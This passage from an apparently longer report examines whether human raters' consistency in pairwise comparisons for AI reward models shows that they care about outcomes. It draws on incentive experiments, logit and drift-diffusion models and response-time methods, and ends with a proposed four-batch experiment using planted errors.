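In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested how pay affected workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In one experiment, workers put sets of traffic-camera images in chronological order. Those who earned more per set completed more sets but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they didn't feel better rewarded than the workers who earned less.

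Mason and Watts varied how much people earned for doing the work, but a bonus for good work tests more directly whether money improves quality. In 2015, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that such bonuses improved work on some Mechanical Turk tasks but not others. They helped when extra effort could improve the result and when the bonus was large enough to notice. *Counting on Consensus* similarly concludes that the effect of bonuses depends on how difficult the task is and how clear the criteria are. There is often no clear criterion for choosing the better of two pieces of advice, so bonuses that improve a task like proofreading can't be assumed to improve these choices.

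Ho and colleagues also found signs that workers act as if their ordinary pay depends partly on quality, because an employer on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for bad work. Experiments that compare a bonus with a flat fee may therefore be comparing a strong incentive with a weaker one. Hourly pay may also give raters an incentive to do good work if they know that a reviewer could remove them.

A 2011 experiment by Jakob Rogstadius and colleagues came closer to changing how much workers cared about the outcome. Workers were more accurate when the task appeared to help others, while higher pay mainly attracted more workers. So a sense of purpose can improve quality even when workers gain nothing personally from the result. But the task had right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a sense of purpose makes preferences more consistent.

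### Choosing for others and having to explain

Raters choose for strangers, and some must also give reasons. Most experiments on choosing for others test whether people take more or less risk on average with someone else's money, not how noisy their choices are.

In 1983, Roland Hagafors and Berndt Brehmer found that people making predictions from several clues could become more consistent when they had to justify their predictions. Consistency here means how closely a person's judgments follow a single rule for combining the clues. It is related to making the same choice twice, but consistent judgments aren't necessarily good ones, because a person can closely follow a bad rule.

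Having to explain a choice can also change what people choose. In 1989, Itamar Simonson found that adding a clearly inferior option made the one it resembled more popular, especially among people who expected to justify their choices to others. Being clearly better than another option is an easy reason to give. The Project Lily contractors write critiques as well as ratings, so they may also favor replies that are easy to justify choosing. For example, a rater can justify preferring the longer reply every time by saying "It covers more points."

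## Whether a rater's consistency shows that the rater cares

Raters can care about their work in three ways. They may care which response people receive, because a bad answer about a drug could harm someone. They may care about doing the job well, as a proofreader may work carefully on a text that bores them. Or they may care about the pay.

Equally consistent raters may have different motives. Suppose a supervisor tells them that the developer has cancelled the project and will delete all the ratings, but that reviewers will still check and pay for the last batch. Raters who cared only about the people using the model would no longer have a reason to read closely, while those who take pride in careful work or need the money might carry on as before.

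A developer who only wants careful ratings may be happy with any of these motives. But the motive matters when someone takes consistent choices as a sign that the rater cares what users get.

### The case for the inference

The best argument that a rater's consistency shows caring is that people choose more consistently when one option matters much more to them than the other, and that they pay closer attention when more is at stake. The experiments with coloured balls and with games for $20 support the second claim, at least on average.

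Researchers can easily confirm the first step by accident. The logit formula assumes that people choose more consistently when utility differences are larger, so anyone who uses it to estimate utilities from a set of choices will find large differences wherever people chose consistently. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using separate choices for the estimate and the test. They had 103 students in Zurich choose between two lotteries at a time. They used 20 of the pairs to estimate each student's taste for risk, then used that estimate to predict how close in value the student would find the lotteries in 37 other pairs. Each of those 37 pairs came up four times, scattered among the rest.

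Students picked the same lottery all four times in 81% of cases, and they were less consistent on pairs with a smaller estimated utility difference. They were inconsistent about 50% of the time on a group of very close pairs, 1.5% of the time on a group of pairs that were far apart, and 16% of the time on 30 new pairs that mostly fell in between.

The relationship is clear in averages but weak for individuals. The estimated utility difference explained only about 5% of the variation in how consistently each student chose on each pair. The true relationship is probably stronger, because estimates from 20 choices are rough and four repeats measure consistency only coarsely. Still, one person's consistency on one pair is weak evidence of how much the choice mattered to them.

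In a second experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues changed the stakes directly by showing 225 people online the same 37 pairs, once at full value and once with every payoff halved. Participants could leave any decision to a free coin toss, and did so in 4.7% of choices at full value and 5.5% at half value. The effect is small, but people were more willing to leave a decision to chance when less was at stake, as the argument predicts.

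Consistency is weaker evidence that a rater cares when raters who don't care are often consistent too. Suppose that 50 of 100 raters care what users receive, and that 45 of those 50 pass a test with repeated pairs. If 5 of the other 50 also pass, 90% of the raters who pass care. If 30 of the others pass, perhaps because they follow a simple rule or want a bonus, only 60% of the raters who pass care.

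### Three raters who make the same choices

Because choices reveal only the ratio of the utility difference to the noise, raters with very different feelings can make the same choices. Consider three raters who judge the same two responses, A and B, many times:

- Ella mildly prefers A, with a utility difference of 1, and judges very precisely, with a noise level of one third.
- Finn strongly prefers A, with a utility difference of 3, and judges less precisely, with a noise level of 1.
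- Grace doesn't mind which response anyone gets. She picks the longer one, which is A, but clicks the wrong button one time in twenty.

For Ella and Finn, the ratio is 3, so the logit formula gives each a 95% chance of choosing A. Grace also chooses A 95% of the time. A reward model trained on any one of the three would score A about 3 points above B. If Grace always chose A, a larger gap would always fit her choices better, so she would seem to have the strongest preference even though she has no feelings about the responses.

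Collecting more comparisons would not help, because if Ella's utilities and her noise were all ten times larger, she would still choose every response as often as she does now.

If developers pool many raters' choices and treat a larger gap in scores as a stronger preference, a consistent habit can outweigh hesitant judgment. Suppose ten raters compare a short, accurate answer with a long one that contains a mistake. Six of them weigh the content and choose the accurate answer 73% of the time. The other four always choose the longer answer. Together, the ten raters choose the accurate answer only 44% of the time, so the reward model gives the longer one a higher score.

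Pooling can also hide a strong preference even when every rater is sincere. Suppose three raters prefer A with a utility difference of 1, a fourth prefers B with a difference of 5, and all four have a noise level of 1. B's average utility is higher by 0.5, but the four raters choose A 55% of the time, so the reward model scores A higher. The fourth rater already picks B more than 99% of the time, so a stronger preference would hardly change the result. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a developer may fail to find the response with the highest average utility even with infinitely many comparisons.

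### Comparing one rater's choices, and comparing raters

It is easier to learn which pairs matter more to one rater than which of two raters cares more. Suppose Ella gives matching answers on 79% of repeated pairs about medicines and 61% of those about films. If her noise is the same for both topics, her typical utility difference is about twice as large for the medicine pairs.

That conclusion holds only if conditions are similar for both topics. The two sets of pairs should be about equally long and difficult, and Ella should be as alert, as familiar with the topic and as likely to remember her first answers in one set as in the other. She also shouldn't use a simple rule that is easier to apply to one topic, and her noise shouldn't grow with the importance of the topic.

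A developer can arrange some of this by mixing the topics within each session and waiting several days before the repeats. But the developer would need about 95 repeated pairs on each topic for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 61% and 79%.

To compare Ella with Finn, the developer must also assume that both are equally noisy, or measure each person's noise separately. More comparisons can't provide that measurement. Suppose the developer tests both raters on pairs in which one response contains an obvious error, and Finn picks the flawed one more often. He may be noisier than Ella, or he may mind errors less.

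The developer must also assume that a unit of utility means the same for Ella as for Finn. Economists call this interpersonal comparability, and the developer cannot test it from either person's choices between two responses.

### Raters who care but choose inconsistently

A rater can care deeply about people and still have no clear preference between two responses. Suppose someone asks whether their dying father is in pain. One reply is accurate but blunt, and the other is gentle but vague. A rater who cares strongly about both honesty and kindness may switch between the replies when asked repeatedly, because the two concerns favor opposite replies about equally. Another rater may give the question no thought and always pick the gentle reply.

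Careful people can therefore look careless when they are tested with repeated pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues use a formula to estimate care from matching answers. Applied to the Zurich students, it would imply that they considered nearly all of the easy lottery pairs carefully, but only a third to a half of the closest ones. A company that repeated mostly close pairs would in effect penalise raters for getting difficult work.

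Manghi and colleagues found that some people also switch on purpose. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested how much of the students' inconsistency this could explain. After the repeated choices, each student could choose either lottery or a mixture that gave a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of playing the first one. Students who had switched to get a mixture should have chosen that same mixture, but the mixtures students chose matched their earlier choices only 15% of the time.

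In the same data, consistency separated firm preferences from weak ones poorly. When students had switched between the two lotteries in a pair, they later chose one outright about half the time, although they could have chosen a mixture. This suggests that many had some preference, though an indifferent person might do the same. In about 61% of the cases where students asked for a mixture, they had earlier picked the same lottery all four times.

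### What response times add

Developers could easily record how long raters take to choose. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times to train reward models on fewer comparisons.

However, raters may take longer because they care about the answer or because they value the options almost equally. In the experiments on effort, people took longer when more money was at stake. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain in *Time Will Tell* that people take longer to discover that they are indifferent than to recognise a clear preference. Likewise, a quick answer may come from a strong preference or from not reading.

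In principle, the drift diffusion model, which Shevlin and colleagues fitted to their choices, can separate these causes. If v is the average speed at which a rater's evidence moves towards A, which is the utility difference, and b is the threshold for choosing either response, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average decision time = b(2P(A) − 1) / v

The first equation is the logit formula with a precision parameter of 2b, so choices alone reveal only the product of b and v. Decision times can separate the two, because they increase with b and decrease with v. Ella's utility difference is a third of Finn's, so she needs a threshold three times as high to be equally consistent, and she takes nine times as long. The table assumes that Finn takes 10 seconds and that Grace needs only a glance to see which response is longer.

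| Rater | Chooses A | Average decision time | Utility difference according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 95% | 90 seconds | 1 |
| Finn | 95% | 10 seconds | 3 |
| Grace | 95% | 2.5 seconds | 6 |

The model is right about Ella and Finn, but it attributes the strongest preference to Grace, who doesn't care which response anyone gets. A developer could discard answers that come too quickly for anyone to have read the responses, but Grace could wait before clicking. Recorded times also include reading time, so a preference between two long responses may look weak unless the developer adjusts for their length.

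The model also assumes that the evidence is equally noisy for everyone. If Finn knows the subject better than Ella, clearer evidence could make him fast and consistent even if his preference is mild. The developer would then face the ratio problem again, because the model measures Finn's preference only relative to the noise in his evidence.

Some recent methods also assume that all raters are equally cautious. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a reward model can't always adapt to new kinds of raters from choices alone, and that response times solve this problem. But it gives every rater the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues assume a common threshold too, though they estimate it from the data. They prove that, under this assumption, choices and response times are enough to recover the average preference of anonymous raters, even if each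 rater makes only one choice.

They tested the method on data from 98 people who chose between smaller sums today and larger sums later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its estimate of people's average preferences scored 0.998, compared with about 0.994 for the standard method. But if raters' thresholds differ, the estimated threshold for the whole group approaches that of the least cautious raters, whose thresholds are lowest.

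Response times are more reliable for comparing one rater's choices with each other than for comparing different raters. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps in reward, so it never compares a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. In simulations, it matched the standard method with 61–83% of the data. But the response times were also simulated, and the tests with language models used agreement between annotators instead, so these results don't show how well the method works with real raters' response times.

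The test in *Time Will Tell* doesn't require a threshold or a formula for the noise. Without some assumption about noise, choices alone can't even show which option someone prefers. Suppose a rater misses a dosing error in response A three times out of five and then prefers A by 1. The other two times, the rater spots the error and prefers B by 4. The rater chooses A 60% of the time but prefers B by 1 on average.

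Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer's solution is to count how often the rater picked each option within each time limit. If the rater picked A at least as often as B within every limit, such as 10 or 20 seconds, they conclude that the rater does not prefer B on average, whatever the distribution of the noise. This assumes that stronger feelings at the moment of choice always lead to faster answers.

The assumption could easily fail for raters. Spotting a dosing error takes careful reading, so raters who spot one and strongly prefer B would answer slowly. The quick answers would mostly be A, and the test would wrongly favour A.

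In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) extend the test to compare the strength of two groups' preferences. They conclude that one group prefers A at least as strongly as the other if, at every time limit, the share of the group choosing A minus the share choosing B is at least as large as in the other group. They first checked the method on questions with clear answers, such as which of two lines is longer, and then used it in a survey of the UK population.

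The method contradicted significant results based on the answers alone for almost 40% of the survey questions. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that in several cases people had given the socially acceptable answer. Raters may likewise choose the response that seems respectable. But the method needs comparable units of utility, and it assumes that a given strength of preference produces the same speed in both groups, so a group of older or slower readers could seem to care less than it does.

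### Asking raters, or charging them

A simpler approach is to ask raters how strongly they prefer a response. *Beyond choice* (2014) reports that people's ratings of how strongly they preferred one lottery to another changed in the expected directions as the lotteries changed. The ten people who rated chatbot responses twice were also more likely to repeat choices they had marked "much better". But one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and raters face no penalty for exaggerating. Kaufmann and colleagues add that rating the strength of a preference takes extra effort and that people may find it hard to judge their own preferences.

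Exaggeration costs more when people have to pay for what they choose. In their third lottery experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues charged for the coin toss in some choices. Participants paid for it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 never did.

A developer could similarly let a rater give up 50 cents to ensure that a user receives the response the rater prefers. A rater who pays probably minds what the user gets, though some may pay to feel generous or to look good. Refusing to pay doesn't show indifference, because the rater may be short of money or think both responses are good enough. Money provides a common unit, but 50 cents is a larger sacrifice for a poorer rater.

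### An experiment with real recipients

An experimenter could separate the three kinds of caring by changing what depends on the choice. For example, an advice service could let 100 raters choose between two replies to people's non-urgent questions about household budgets. Each rater would work through four batches in random order:

| | Flat pay | Flat pay plus a chance of $20 for catching errors |
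|---|---|---|
| Nobody receives the replies | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
| The service sends the chosen replies | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |

The experimenters would tell raters truthfully which batch they were working on. Every batch would include some test pairs in which one reply contains a planted error, and raters would know that the service never sends these. The error would be in the longer reply half the time, so a rater couldn't find it by comparing lengths. The bonus would depend on catching errors and not on repeating answers.

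A few days later, each rater would judge 15 ordinary pairs from each batch again, with the two replies swapped left to right and the same stakes as before. The service would wait for this second judgment, then send the reply the rater chose on one of the two occasions, picked at random. Each condition would have 1,500 repeated pairs. About 1,250 would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in matching answers from 70% to 75%, though somewhat more would be needed if the effect varies a lot between raters.

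At the end, raters would see a few new pairs of replies and could privately give up 50 cents to have the service send the reply they preferred instead of one picked by a coin toss.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Raters repeat more choices and catch more errors when real people receive the replies, even without a bonus | They mind what people receive |
| They improve only when they can earn a bonus | They mind about the pay |
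| They repeat choices and catch errors equally well in every batch | They mind about doing the job well, or find the task easy |
| They repeat choices in every batch but miss the errors | They follow a simple rule, or lack the skill to see the errors |
| They catch more errors at higher stakes but repeat no more choices | They try harder, but the ordinary pairs are too close for effort to settle |
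| They choose inconsistently in every batch but often give up the 50 cents | They mind what people receive but can't reliably tell which reply is better |

Feeling watched could also explain the first result, since it may make raters work harder when real people receive the replies. If the same raters also gave up money in private, it would be more likely that they cared about the recipients.

If the bonus made no difference, raters might not care about the money, or they might already be working as carefully as they could. The planted errors would help distinguish these explanations, because a rater who caught nearly all of them on flat pay had little room to improve.

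Because each rater would work under all four conditions, the experimenters could measure the effect of the stakes without assuming that Ella and Finn have the same noise or the same units of utility. They still couldn't tell which of the two cares more. If only Ella became much more consistent when real people received the replies, Finn might have been reading carefully from the start.
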